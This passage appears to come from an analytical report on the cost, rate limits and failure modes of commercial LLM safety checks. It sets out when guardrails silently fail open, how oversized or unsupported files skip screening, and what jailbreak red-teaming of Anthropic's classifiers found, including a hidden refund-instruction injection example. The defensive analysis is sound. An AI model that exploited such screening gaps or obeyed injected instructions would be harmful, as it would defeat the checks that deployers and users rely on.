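AWS's limits depend on the region. In Northern Virginia, the default limits allow 3,000 exchanges like the shop's per minute, because the cap on calls is reached before the cap on text. In Frankfurt, with AWS's standard content filter, the cap on text allows 1,000 per minute. In the regions with the lowest limits, it allows only 500.

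The furniture shop won't come near any of these limits. Even if all 10,000 of its monthly exchanges arrived on one day, they would average seven a minute. A deployer with 10 million exchanges a month averages about 230 a minute, but if its traffic peaks at three times that rate, it needs nearly 700 a minute, which exceeds Google's default quota. Its bill from Google would be only $500 a month, so it could run out of quota well before the price became a serious concern. At 100 million a month, the average alone is about 2,300 a minute, already well over that quota.

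Deployers can ask for higher limits. AWS marks its caps on calls and text as adjustable, and Google tells customers who need more than 1,200 calls to contact support. Asking is probably easy for a company with an account manager, but someone has to foresee the need before a busy day. AWS also warns that it may reject a sudden burst of calls to InvokeGuardrailChecks even when the total for the minute is within the limit.

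Models often have much higher quotas than the safety checks. AWS Fundamentals, a site that tracks AWS's limits, lists a default of 10,000 requests a minute for DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. In a region with the lowest guardrail limits, a deployer could generate twenty times as many short responses as it could screen. As traffic grows, the check reaches its limit first, and what happens to exchanges beyond that limit depends on the application's code.

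### Documents, images and agents

Price matters more when an application screens a lot of text for each task. The next table is based on 10,000 tasks a month and one kind of check. The document example has 200,000 characters, roughly the length of a long contract. In the agent example, the agent takes 30 steps, and at each step it sends a 500-character request to a tool and gets back 8,000 characters.

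| Each task | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short exchange | $4.50 | $0.30 | $11.40 |
| One image | $7.50 | No separate price | $7.50 |
| One long document | $300 | $50 | $760 |
| An agent task, checking new text only | $405 | $64 | $1,026 |
| The same task, rechecking all earlier text at each step | $5,940 | $988 | $15,048 |

Safety checks also add little to the cost of images. AWS sells several image-editing services from Stability AI at $0.07 per image, so a $0.00075 check adds about 1 per cent. Screening video at one frame a second would cost 4.5 cents a minute, which could become expensive for a site where users upload many hours of footage.

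Long documents are expensive and awkward to screen. A 200,000-character contract uses 200 text units, which is one second of AWS's quota in the regions with the highest limits and eight seconds in those with the lowest. The preview version of Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepted at most 10,000 characters per call, so the deployer would have had to split the contract into 20 pieces.

Grounding checks greatly increase the amount of text billed per chat, because AWS charges for the source text as well as the question and the response. If the furniture shop's returns policy runs to 20,000 characters, each exchange uses 22 text units instead of three. At $0.10 per 1,000 units, the grounding check costs $22 a month for 10,000 exchanges, almost five times as much as the content filter. Adding checks for denied topics and personal data brings the shop's total to $34. The shop can still afford that,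 but the same checks would cost $340,000 a month for a deployer with 100 million similar exchanges.

The cost of screening an agent's text depends heavily on how the developer writes the program. Suppose each of n steps adds s text units. If the program screens only new text, the deployer pays for s·n units. Many agents resend the whole history to the model at every step, and if the program screens the history each time too, the deployer pays for about s·n(n + 1)/2 units, which is about fifteen times as much over 30 steps. The deployer can avoid most of the extra cost by marking only the new text for screening, but then has to be sure that the earlier text was checked when it first arrived.

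In *Agent playground billing with an outrageous unexpected charge*, Noirot (2025) reports setting up three agents on Microsoft's platform, with one coordinating the others. A conversation of about ten exchanges used some 500,000 tokens, or about 50,000 per exchange, a hundred times as many as the shop's. At AWS's rate of $0.60 per million tokens, checking all of that text once would have cost about three cents per exchange. Token use can vary widely, though. One task used more than 30,000 tokens when Noirot ran it but only 3,000 when a friend tried it.

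Turbo360 advises customers to reduce such bills by storing the results for identical messages, shortening long inputs, running grounding checks only where needed, and using Prompt Shields only on text that users control. Reusing stored results saves money at little risk. The advice on Prompt Shields is sound for prompts written by the application's own code, but harder to apply to an agent, whose internal messages may contain text from a web page or a supplier's PDF. A developer who treats those messages as trusted would stop checking them for injections such as the furniture shop's hidden refund instruction.

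### The check's share of the bill

A deployer may judge a check by comparing its price with the model's. For the furniture shop, suppose each customer message goes to the model with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and the shop screens only the message and the response. The model then reads 2,125 tokens and writes 375. The table shows the check's share of the combined cost of model and check, using AWS's US prices for the models.

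| Model | Model's cost per exchange | AWS check | Google check | Microsoft check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | $0.00012 | 80% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.00045 | 50% | 10% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.0020 | 18% | 2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | $0.0036 | 11% | 1% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0240 | 2% | 0.2% | 5% |

With Gemma 4 31B, an inexpensive model from Google, one AWS filter costs as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is no longer a leading model, but it is a useful example of an expensive one because AWS charges $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for it. Many advanced models write out long reasoning before they respond, and hosts usually bill this as output. Another 2,000 output tokens at the Claude price would reduce the AWS check's share of the cost to about half of 1 per cent. A firm that pays for an expensive model would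 hardly notice the cost of a basic check.

The check's share of the bill rises if models get cheaper and the check doesn't. If an exchange costs c to check and m to generate, the share is c/(c + m), which approaches 100 per cent as m approaches zero. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the furniture shop's DeepSeek charge fell at that rate for a year, its monthly bill for 10,000 exchanges, including the AWS filter, would fall from about $24.60 to $6.05. The filter would still cost $4.50, so its share would rise from 18 to 74 per cent.

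This calculation probably overstates the change for most deployers. Many will use the savings to move to a better model instead of running the old one for less, so m won't fall 13-fold. The price of checks can fall too, though AWS made one large cut and then left its price unchanged for at least 20 months.

When a safety check is a language model, its price may follow model prices more closely. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model. If the shop sends it a 1,000-token policy with each prompt and each response, and gets back 100 tokens each time, checking an exchange costs about $0.0002, less than half the price of the AWS filter. The guard model's default quota is also higher, at 10,000 requests a minute.

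People who pay the bills sometimes care about the share, though a strictly rational deployer would ignore it because the model's price isn't in the earlier formula. Noirot found a €10 charge for one day of "safety evaluation" and calculated that it came to €20 per million tokens, compared with about €3 for the model, GPT-4.1. Noirot called the charge unacceptable and explained to other users how to disable the feature, which had been on by default. Dziaugys (2025), in *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?*, asked Microsoft's support forum why safety charges were ten times all other costs combined.

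The feature in these complaints evaluates exchanges without blocking them, so turning it off did not by itself remove any protection. Two complaints are also too few to show how common the reaction is. The reply to Dziaugys is more informative, because the contractor who wrote it, a moderator of Microsoft's support forum, explained how to switch the evaluations off and then suggested ways to spend less on safety checks in general. These included checking either prompts or responses but not both unless necessary, and checking only a sample of low-risk messages. Metered prices would be expected to encourage this kind of sampling.

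Customers may be charged by usage even for a safety check that comes bundled with a model. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, Microsoft applies its default filter to models rented through one type of deployment, but may bill for the filtering at Content Safety prices. If the filter blocks a prompt or response, the customer pays for both the filtering and the call to the model. These charges give customers a reason to turn the filter off, which they can do with a switch on the deployment page.

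### List prices and actual bills

List prices vary by place. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is a separate set of data centres with its own price list. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists content filters and denied topics there at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, and personal data at €0.17. Those figures are over 70 per cent higher than the American ones even before conversion from euros to dollars.

Large customers may pay less than the list price. Microsoft describes its published prices as estimates that depend on the customer's agreement with it. Customers who run the check on their own machines without a connection to Microsoft's cloud can buy a yearly commitment of up to 720 million text records, enough for 20 million short exchanges a month. None of these price lists shows how many deployers buy a check or how much of their traffic they send through it.

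Google includes 3 billion tokens of screening a month in the subscription version of Security Command Center, its security platform. A bank that already subscribes can screen its first 6 million short exchanges each month at no extra charge, so up to that point it has no financial reason to screen only a sample. The furniture shop, without the subscription, would pay 30 cents a month to screen everything, plus the cost of a developer's time to set it up.

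## What happens when a quota runs out or a check fails

A deployer that has chosen and budgeted for a safety check can still end up with unchecked exchanges. The furniture shop's program sends each prompt to the safety service, which returns a three-digit status code that reports how the call went. Code 200 means the call succeeded, and it comes with a verdict on the text. If the shop has reached its quota, the code is usually 429, the standard code for too many requests, and the shop gets no verdict.

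The program may then wait and call again. If every retry fails, or the developer wrote no retries, the program has a customer's prompt but no result from the safety check. It either fails open and sends the prompt to the model, or fails closed and shows the customer an error. Some developers will have made this choice without noticing. A program with no error handling usually stops at the failed call, so it fails closed. If the developer wrote the program to ignore errors so that the chatbot won't crash, a failed call lets the prompt through.

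The output check can fail in the same way, after the model has written a response that the deployer has to pay for. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* documents a gateway, which is software that relays calls between applications and models. If that gateway fails open, the customer gets the response unscreened. If it fails closed, the customer gets an error, even if the response was fine.

### Four causes of a missing verdict

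| Cause | What the program typically receives | When another attempt can work |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly free allowance spent | A refused call | Next month, or once the deployer starts paying |
| Rate limit reached | Error 429 | Within about a minute |
| Outage or timeout | Error 503, or no reply at all | When the service recovers |
| Input too large | An error, or a result marked as skipped | Only after the program splits the text |

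A program that treats all four alike will handle some of them badly. For example, retrying makes sense after a brief outage but is pointless when a file is over the size limit. Error codes help to some extent. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes*, which covers calls to models hosted by AWS, distinguishes error 429, for a customer over its quota, from error 529, for a model whose total demand across customers is too high.

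Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a set of practice questions on a personal blog, points out that AWS uses the same error name for a limit on tokens per minute and a limit on tokens per day. The per-minute limit clears after a short wait, but the daily limit clears only the next day. In the blog's example, a job that retried after every kind of error ran for six hours and still failed.

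### When a free allowance runs out

Microsoft's free allowance of 5,000 text records covers about 1,700 of the furniture shop's 10,000 monthly exchanges. At about 333 exchanges a day, the shop would use it up in five days.

Microsoft describes what happens at the limit in two ways. *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* says usage "is stopped", while *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* says it is "throttled", which could mean that calls only slow down. Both pages rule out extra charges on the free tier, so the shop can't run up a bill by accident, but it should plan for a complete stop.

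If the shop's program fails open, about 8,300 exchanges go through unchecked and coverage for the month is 17 per cent, all of it in the first five days. If the program fails closed, the chatbot turns customers away for the other 25 days. The shop would hear about that within hours and then either pay for the check (about $11 a month at Microsoft's rate) or remove it. When the program fails open, nobody complains, so the shop could carry on for a year with its owner still believing that the chatbot has the guardrail the developer installed.

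The shop could make the allowance last half the month by screening only the prompts, which use one record each. Screening one exchange in six would make the allowance last the whole month, but coverage would still be about 17 per cent.

### When traffic exceeds the rate limit

Larger deployers are more likely to hit a rate limit. Suppose an application handles 900 exchanges a minute and calls Google's Model Armor twice for each, making 1,800 calls a minute. The default quota is 1,200, so 600 calls, a third of the total, fail with error 429.

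More than a third of exchanges miss a check, because each exchange needs two successful calls. If failures are independent, the chance that both calls succeed is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 per cent. Out of 900 exchanges, 400 would get both checks, 400 only one, and 100 neither. A dashboard showing that two thirds of calls succeed would greatly overstate how many exchanges get both checks.

Failures may well not be independent. If the quota refills at the start of each minute and calls arrive at an even rate, the application uses up its 1,200 calls in 40 seconds and has none for the last 20. With a model that takes two seconds to respond, about 63 per cent of exchanges would get both checks and 30 per cent would get neither. The total number of checks is the same as it would be with independent failures, but three times as many exchanges go unchecked.

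These figures apply to a program that fails open. One that fails closed makes fewer calls, because it never asks for a check on the response to a prompt it has refused. If a share p of calls succeeds, the program makes 900 input calls and 900·p output calls, and

p · 900 · (1 + p) = 1,200

which gives a p of about 0.76. The application then completes about 520 exchanges a minute, all of them with both checks, and turns away the other 380. A program that counted its own calls could do better still by starting only 600 exchanges a minute and asking the remaining customers to wait.

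Other applications can also use up the quota, because Google Cloud sets quotas per project and every application in a project shares them. If a bank runs a marketing chatbot and a customer-service chatbot in one project, a busy day for the first could leave the second without checks. Google also lists a lower limit of 600 requests a minute that can apply when a customer connects Model Armor to Google's other services. Under that limit, two thirds of the 1,800 calls a minute from the application above would fail. If the failures were independent, only 11 per cent of exchanges would get both checks.

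### Outages in checks that come with the model

When the host runs the check, the host has usually chosen what happens in an outage. Developers can easily miss it when Microsoft's bundled filter fails open. Microsoft's example of an unscreened response has status code 200, the same as a normal success, and contains the model's text as usual. The only sign of trouble is an error object among the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered", so a program that reads only the model's text will not detect the failure. Microsoft advises developers to look for this object. A developer who does so can hold back the unscreened response, which in effect makes the filter fail closed.

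Google lets customers connect Model Armor directly to its hosted Gemini models to screen prompts and responses without changing the application's code. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this integration skips the check and continues with the request if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error, or isn't offered in the region where the model runs. Google acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

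An outage is temporary, but if a deployer's requests always go to a region without Model Armor, it would never check any of them, even with the integration switched on.

Google treats quota and permission problems differently from its own outages. If the deployer has selected the mode that blocks violations, the integration still reports these problems as errors. The distinction is reasonable because a deployer can fix its own quota but not an outage at Google. Google doesn't document whether the affected request then fails or goes through, so a deployer would have to test it.

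Deployers can also call Model Armor directly from their applications. Google Cloud's *Overview* of integration options describes the service as purely a detector in this setup. The application's own code controls whether anything is blocked, and so also what happens when no verdict arrives.

### Text and files that are too large

Safety services limit how much they screen at once. Model Armor's filters for harmful content and attacks on the model cover up to 65,536 tokens, about 262,000 characters. Its filter for personal and other sensitive data covers about 130,000 tokens of English text. The service skips files over 4 megabytes and scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text.

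The 200,000-character contract used earlier to estimate costs fits within all these limits. A contract of 300,000 characters, or about 75,000 tokens, would fit the sensitive-data filter's limit but exceed the others. A filter that finds a violation in an overlong text still reports it. If it finds none, it returns a result marked as skipped, with a message that the text exceeded the token limit. A deployer's program therefore has to distinguish three results: violation, no violation and skipped. A program that checks only for violations will treat a skipped contract as clean.

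Microsoft's text check has the same limit of 10,000 characters a call as the preview of Prompt Shields, according to a guide by Defra, the British environment department. If a deployer splits the 200,000-character contract to fit this limit, a harmful passage divided between two pieces might look harmless in each. Overlapping the pieces by 500 characters reduces that risk and brings the number of calls to 21. With or without the overlap, one document uses as many calls as ten ordinary exchanges, so the deployer reaches the rate limit sooner.

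Gateways add their own rules for attachments. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes a connector that, by default, blocks documents over 4 megabytes and attachments that are only links to files stored elsewhere, since the gateway has no content from those files to send for screening. Customers can change both rules, but the connector lets images through unscanned whatever the settings.

Some files go unscreened without any error. Google's direct integration with Gemini doesn't support PDFs or other documents, so it wouldn't examine the furniture supplier's PDF with the hidden refund instruction. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, warns that the gateway doesn't screen files an application uploads separately for later use, and that its usage records don't show that the screening is missing.

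### Defaults in gateways and software libraries

The next table shows what several products do by default when a check can't run. Besides the LiteLLM and AISIX documentation, it draws on LiteLLM's pages about checks from three outside vendors: *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, *Vigil Guard* and the page for PromptGuard. Routero is another gateway. OpenAI's *Quickstart* and Mend's *Error handling* describe libraries, which are ready-made code that developers include in their own programs. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin for Prisma AIRS, a commercial scanning service.

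| Product | Default when the check cannot run |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, general connector | Refuses the exchange |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Refuses the exchange |
| LiteLLM with PromptGuard | Refuses the exchange |
| LiteLLM with Google Model Armor | Refuses the exchange |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan Cygnal | Lets it through |
| API7's AISIX, version 0.11.0 onwards | Refuses the exchange |
| cdot65's plugin for Prisma AIRS | Refuses the exchange |
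| Routero | Lets it through |
| OpenAI's guardrails library | Lets it through |
| Mend's guardrails library | Lets it through |

All of these products let the deployer change the default. The table isn't a representative sample of the market and doesn't show how many deployers keep the default. But defaults differ even within one gateway, so a deployer can't assume either behaviour. A LiteLLM customer who replaced Vigil Guard with Gray Swan's Cygnal, perhaps because Cygnal had scored better in a test, would switch from failing closed to failing open without choosing to.

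The same check can also have two failure settings. In Fiddler's instructions for connecting its guardrail to LiteLLM, one setting refuses the exchange by default when the gateway can't reach Fiddler, and another lets it through by default when a detector fails inside Fiddler's service. A deployer that knew only of the first setting would believe its application refused any exchange that couldn't be checked.

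The names of the modes can also mislead. OpenAI's library calls the mode that continues after an error "fail-safe" and the stricter one "fail-secure". In fail-safe mode, a check that couldn't run returns the same result as one that found nothing wrong. OpenAI's example of such an error is an invalid model name, which is more worrying than an outage because it doesn't go away. A developer who mistyped the checking model's name could launch an application in which that check never runs. Mend's library also continues by default, but it marks the result as a failed execution, so a program can detect the problem.

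Since version 0.11.0, AISIX has by default refused requests when the checking service is unreachable, whereas earlier versions let them through. The change affects deployers who configure the open-source version with a text file and never filled in this setting. After they upgrade, an outage that their users would not have noticed before can stop the chatbot. Existing guardrails in the paid edition are unaffected because that edition always stored an explicit choice. AISIX also treats throttling by the checking service as a failure, so the same default applies when a quota runs out.

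LiteLLM says its default is strict because a guardrail is usually a security control. It advises customers to fail open only when availability matters more to them than security. Hosts have a different incentive, because customers will blame them if a broken filter makes model calls fail. That may be why Microsoft and Google both chose to let model calls continue during filter outages, though neither company gives this reason.

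### When to let unchecked exchanges through

The formula for buying a check can be adapted to this decision. If a check is down and the application lets one exchange through, the deployer loses the protection it would have had, worth d·p·L on average. Refusing the exchange costs about m, the lost margin. The deployer should therefore fail closed only if

d·p·L > m

With the invented figures used earlier, the left side is $0.00016 and m is $0.10, so the furniture shop should clearly fail open. Counting harm to other people raises the left side to $0.00416, which justifies running the check at a total cost of $0.00055 but is still far too little to justify turning a customer away. The shop can therefore consistently insist on the check in normal times and carry on without it when it is unavailable for ten minutes.

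That reasoning holds for short failures. But when a free allowance runs out every month, the shop could pay for the check, so closing the chatbot is the wrong alternative to compare with. The formula also assumes that exchanges that miss the check are no more likely to be harmful than the rest. This is plausible for a random outage but less so for oversized files, which contain more text and so more that could be harmful.

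The result changes when the application can do more damage. Suppose the shop lets an agent issue refunds, one task in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction that would cost $500, and the check catches 80 per cent of them. The check then saves $0.40 per task, four times the cost of refusing. The agent should stop when the check is unavailable, and a refund that arrives an hour late does little harm. For a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon, one failure could be catastrophic, so this average is a poor guide and failing closed is safer.

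A chatbot for people in distress is harder to judge. An unchecked response might encourage self-harm, but an error message could leave someone without support when they need it. A developer can avoid both by having the program show a prewritten message with a helpline number whenever a check fails. The furniture shop could similarly pass customers to its staff, or let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries but pause refunds.

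A deployer can vary the rule by check or by the cause of the failure. AISIX has a separate setting for each check and, when an outside service runs the check, separate settings for prompts and responses. A bank could fail open on a filter for competitors' names and fail closed on one for account numbers. LiteLLM's general connector has a setting that lets exchanges through when the safety service is unreachable but refuses them after other errors, including error 429. A brief outage would then pass unnoticed, while an exhausted quota would produce errors that somebody would have to deal with.

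### Retries, queues and backup checks

Programs usually retry with exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four. Programmers add a random amount of time, called jitter, to each wait so that thousands of failed calls aren't all retried at the same instant. AWS recommends both for its safety checks, along with spreading calls evenly over time.

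Retries work well for short bursts and dropped connections, but they do little for a chat window once a per-minute quota has run out. AWS advises customers who reach such a quota for its models to keep retrying for a full minute, which takes six retries if the waits start at one second and double each time. Few people using a chat would wait that long for a reply. Each failed retry also adds a call, so an application whose normal traffic exceeds the quota only increases its own load by retrying.

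LiteLLM's general connector retries a check only when the connection is lost or the reply times out. It never retries after an error code, so a 429 immediately triggers the rule for failing open or closed. Each retry gets the full time limit again, so with a five-second limit and one retry, one check can delay an exchange by ten seconds, and two checks can delay it by twenty. Gray Swan's check in the same gateway has a default limit of 30 seconds, so even an application that fails open may keep the customer waiting half a minute before continuing without the check.

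A queue handles longer peaks if the work isn't urgent. Suppose the application with 900 exchanges a minute stays that busy for ten minutes and queues the excess calls. By the end, 6,000 calls are waiting, and at 1,200 a minute the last one waits five minutes. If traffic then drops to 300 exchanges a minute, the queue clears in another ten minutes. A five-minute wait would be fine for an application that drafts email replies, but a customer in a chat would have left.

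A local backup check keeps some protection in place when the main service is unavailable. It could be an open guard model on the deployer's own processor or something much simpler, such as AISIX's built-in filters for keywords and personal data. These filters run inside the gateway, so an outage or quota at an outside service doesn't stop them, but they are cruder. If the main check catches 80 per cent of harmful prompts but is unavailable for a third of calls, and the backup catches 40 per cent, the two together catch 67 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if the application fails open. But the backup has its own fixed cost, and a small deployer that chose a free service to avoid such costs is unlikely to build a second check behind it.

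Google suggests that deployers requesting a higher rate limit estimate their peak number of calls and add 20 to 30 per cent. For 900 exchanges a minute, at two calls each, that means a quota of 2,160 to 2,340 calls a minute.

### Finding out that checks did not run

Failing open is much less risky if somebody knows about it. LiteLLM's general connector logs every such case at the highest severity level, with an identifier for the exchange, so deployers can set up an alert. AISIX counts exchanges that went through after a failed check and records the cause of each. Portkey, another gateway, lists checks that ended in an error separately from those that passed or failed.

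These records are incomplete. AISIX normally holds back a streamed response until it has screened the text, and it blocks a response that exceeds its buffer of about 262,000 characters. A deployer can configure it to release such responses instead, but AISIX doesn't count those as unchecked traffic. Portkey runs output checks on a streamed response only after sending the whole response, and it takes no action on the result. Its log could show a completed check that found a violation in text the customer had already read.

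A check may have been skipped even when no error appears. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, notes that this can happen in Google's integration with Gemini, where a response may look normal without having been screened. It advises deployers to turn on Google's logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results. Dividing the number of completed verdicts by the number of exchanges that should have had one is safer still, because it also reveals gaps caused by missing regions, unsupported files and incorrect settings.

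None of the documentation for the products discussed here gives a measured rate of skipped checks. The closest is Google's "occasionally", which could mean one exchange in a million or one in a thousand. The documentation shows that checks can be skipped, but only the hosts, gateway companies and deployers have the logs needed to measure how often.

A deployer reported on the support forum of Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation site, that a filter worked in direct tests of a model but not when an agent used the same model. The failure didn't involve a quota. A responder said that the fault was on Microsoft's side, that other users had reported very similar problems, and that the product team was looking into it. In the meantime, the responder suggested moving to a newer version of the platform or screening the text separately with Microsoft's metered check.

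## Experiments on the cost and accuracy of safety checks

The listed price of a safety check may be far higher than the cost of running it. Researchers have measured the running cost directly, along with the share of harmful exchanges a check catches and the share of harmless ones it blocks. Their experiments suggest that a good check can be very cheap for a company that runs the model itself, but the cheap checks available to everyone else are less dependable.

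### Anthropic's checks in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed cost figures come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of checks, one for prompts and one for responses, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained versions of Claude to tell them apart. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single attack methods that work on most questions in a subject.

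The first of the two versions in the paper was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get ten forbidden questions answered. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype was too strict for everyday use. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes its refusal rates and computing costs as high.

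The second version used a smaller Claude model and covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on Anthropic's chat service by 0.38 percentage points. An automated test replaced the human attackers, and the protected model refused over 95 per cent of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the checks. The 3,000 hours of human testing therefore provide little evidence about this version. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

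*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 design with three successors. The table sets the 2025 design's computing cost at 100. An attack method counts as a breach if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost | Breaches found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
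|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response checks (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads prompt and response together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold cut in computing cost is measured against the single check at 150, which Anthropic had built a few steps earlier in the same project. Compared with the 2025 design, the cut is about 29-fold. If the 2025 design still added 23.7 per cent to inference cost, the production system would add 0.8 per cent, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of about 1 per cent.

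The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic ran the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05 per cent. The paper compares this with 0.38 per cent a year earlier, an almost eightfold reduction. However, the table in the same paper gives the 2025 design a rate of 0.073 per cent, and the reduction from that rate would be about a third.

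One breach in 198,000 attempts is also a small number from which to estimate a rate. At the 2025 design's rate, the testers would have found about 3.7 breaches on average, and would have had about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The evidence for reading the prompt and response together is better. The three newer systems had a total of eight breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the 2025 design's rate. However, Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

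### How a cascade saves money

A cascade puts a cheap check in front of a costlier one. The cheap check screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. If the cheap check costs c1 per exchange, the costlier one c2, and a share q of exchanges goes on to the second stage, then

total cost = c1 + q·c2

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per check as the second, and about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

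By this formula, the cascade should cost 57 per cent less than running the second check on everything, but the measured saving was closer to 44 per cent. The total drop, from 150 to 27.8, was larger because Anthropic had also switched to a newer second-stage model, which alone cut the cost to a third.

The first stage can wrongly flag a fair number of harmless exchanges, because those go to a better check instead of being refused outright. But it needs to catch most harmful ones, because the second stage checks only what the first flags. If the first stage flags 90 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 90 per cent of those, the cascade stops only 81 per cent of all harmful exchanges.

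By the same formula, the cost would have fallen by only 23 per cent even if Anthropic's first stage had passed nothing on. Making the first stage cheaper could save much more.

### Probes that read the model's own activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers in every layer, called activations. They contain information about the subject of the text, and a small program called a probe can use them to estimate whether the text is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

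p = σ(w·a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training finds values of w and b that separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

A probe adds little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate checking model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

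A probe is harder to train if it must work while a response is still being generated. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful response often begins with harmless sentences. If every token counted equally as harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't trigger a block.

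The best probe let roughly 1.4 per cent of about 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeed, almost as few as a separate check built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either one alone.

In Anthropic's production system, the probe is the first stage of a cascade. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent to the Haiku-based check. With c1 close to zero, the formula gives a total of 0.055·c2, about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade. That matches the eightfold saving in the paper.

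Other researchers have had similar results. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with only 5,377 weights scored 86.9 out of 100 at spotting harmful prompts, and one with 1.4 million weights scored 88.2. Both did better in preliminary tests than the much larger language models used for comparison. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several more experiments in which a probe came before a language-model check.

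But a probe needs the activations, which exist only in the memory of the computer that runs the model. A furniture shop that rents a model receives only text, so neither the shop nor a guardrail vendor it hires can use a probe. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which describes a standalone check, points out that a probe works only with the model it was made for and can't screen a prompt before that model starts processing it. A deployer that runs an open model on its own hardware could train a probe, but would need labelled examples and have to repeat the work after changing models. A host can spread that work over all its customers, which gives it a cost advantage that no outside vendor can match.

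### Small classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

Deployers without access to activations can still use a small classifier that reads the text itself. Researchers usually compare classifiers by their F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Recall, R, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, the same quantity as d in the earlier formula. Then

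F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The score depends heavily on how common harm is in the test. The check in the invented example catches 80 per cent of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless exchanges. It would score 0.89 on a test in which half the exchanges are harmful. On the shop's traffic, where one in 10,000 is harmful, it would score 0.14, because most of the exchanges it flagged would be harmless.

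Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested how much accuracy a deployer loses by using a very small classifier to detect jailbreaks. The simplest classifiers they tested count words and short phrases, and run on an ordinary processor. The largest, a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion weights, needs a graphics processor. They estimate that checking a million prompts costs $0.17 with the simplest classifier and $13.54 with Gemma, about 80 times as much.

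The cost formula printed in the paper leaves out a factor of 1,000 needed to convert milliseconds to seconds. The correct version is

cost per million prompts = hourly price of the machine × seconds per prompt × 1,000,000 / 3,600

The simplest classifier takes 0.00336 seconds per prompt on a machine that costs $0.202 an hour, so a million prompts cost $0.19, not $0.17. The figure for Gemma is correct and is about 72 times as high. Both estimates are rough because the researchers timed the classifiers on their own powerful machines but applied Amazon's prices for smaller ones. They also assumed that the machine is never idle, which wouldn't be true for the furniture shop.

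AWS's content filter costs $150 for a million short prompts, eleven times the estimate for Gemma. Google charges about $12.50 for a million prompts of 500 characters, slightly less than the estimate. AWS may use a larger model, and its price has to cover support and spare capacity, but computing costs alone probably don't explain the difference between the two prices.

The next table shows the accuracy of five classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The familiar attacks came from the same collections as the training examples, and the unfamiliar ones came from five other collections. The last column shows accuracy on familiar attacks with altered spelling.

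| Classifier | Cost per million prompts | F1, familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks caught | F1, altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based support vector machine | $0.19 | 0.964 | 27% | 0.910 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | $2.77 | 0.968 | 26% | 0.948 |
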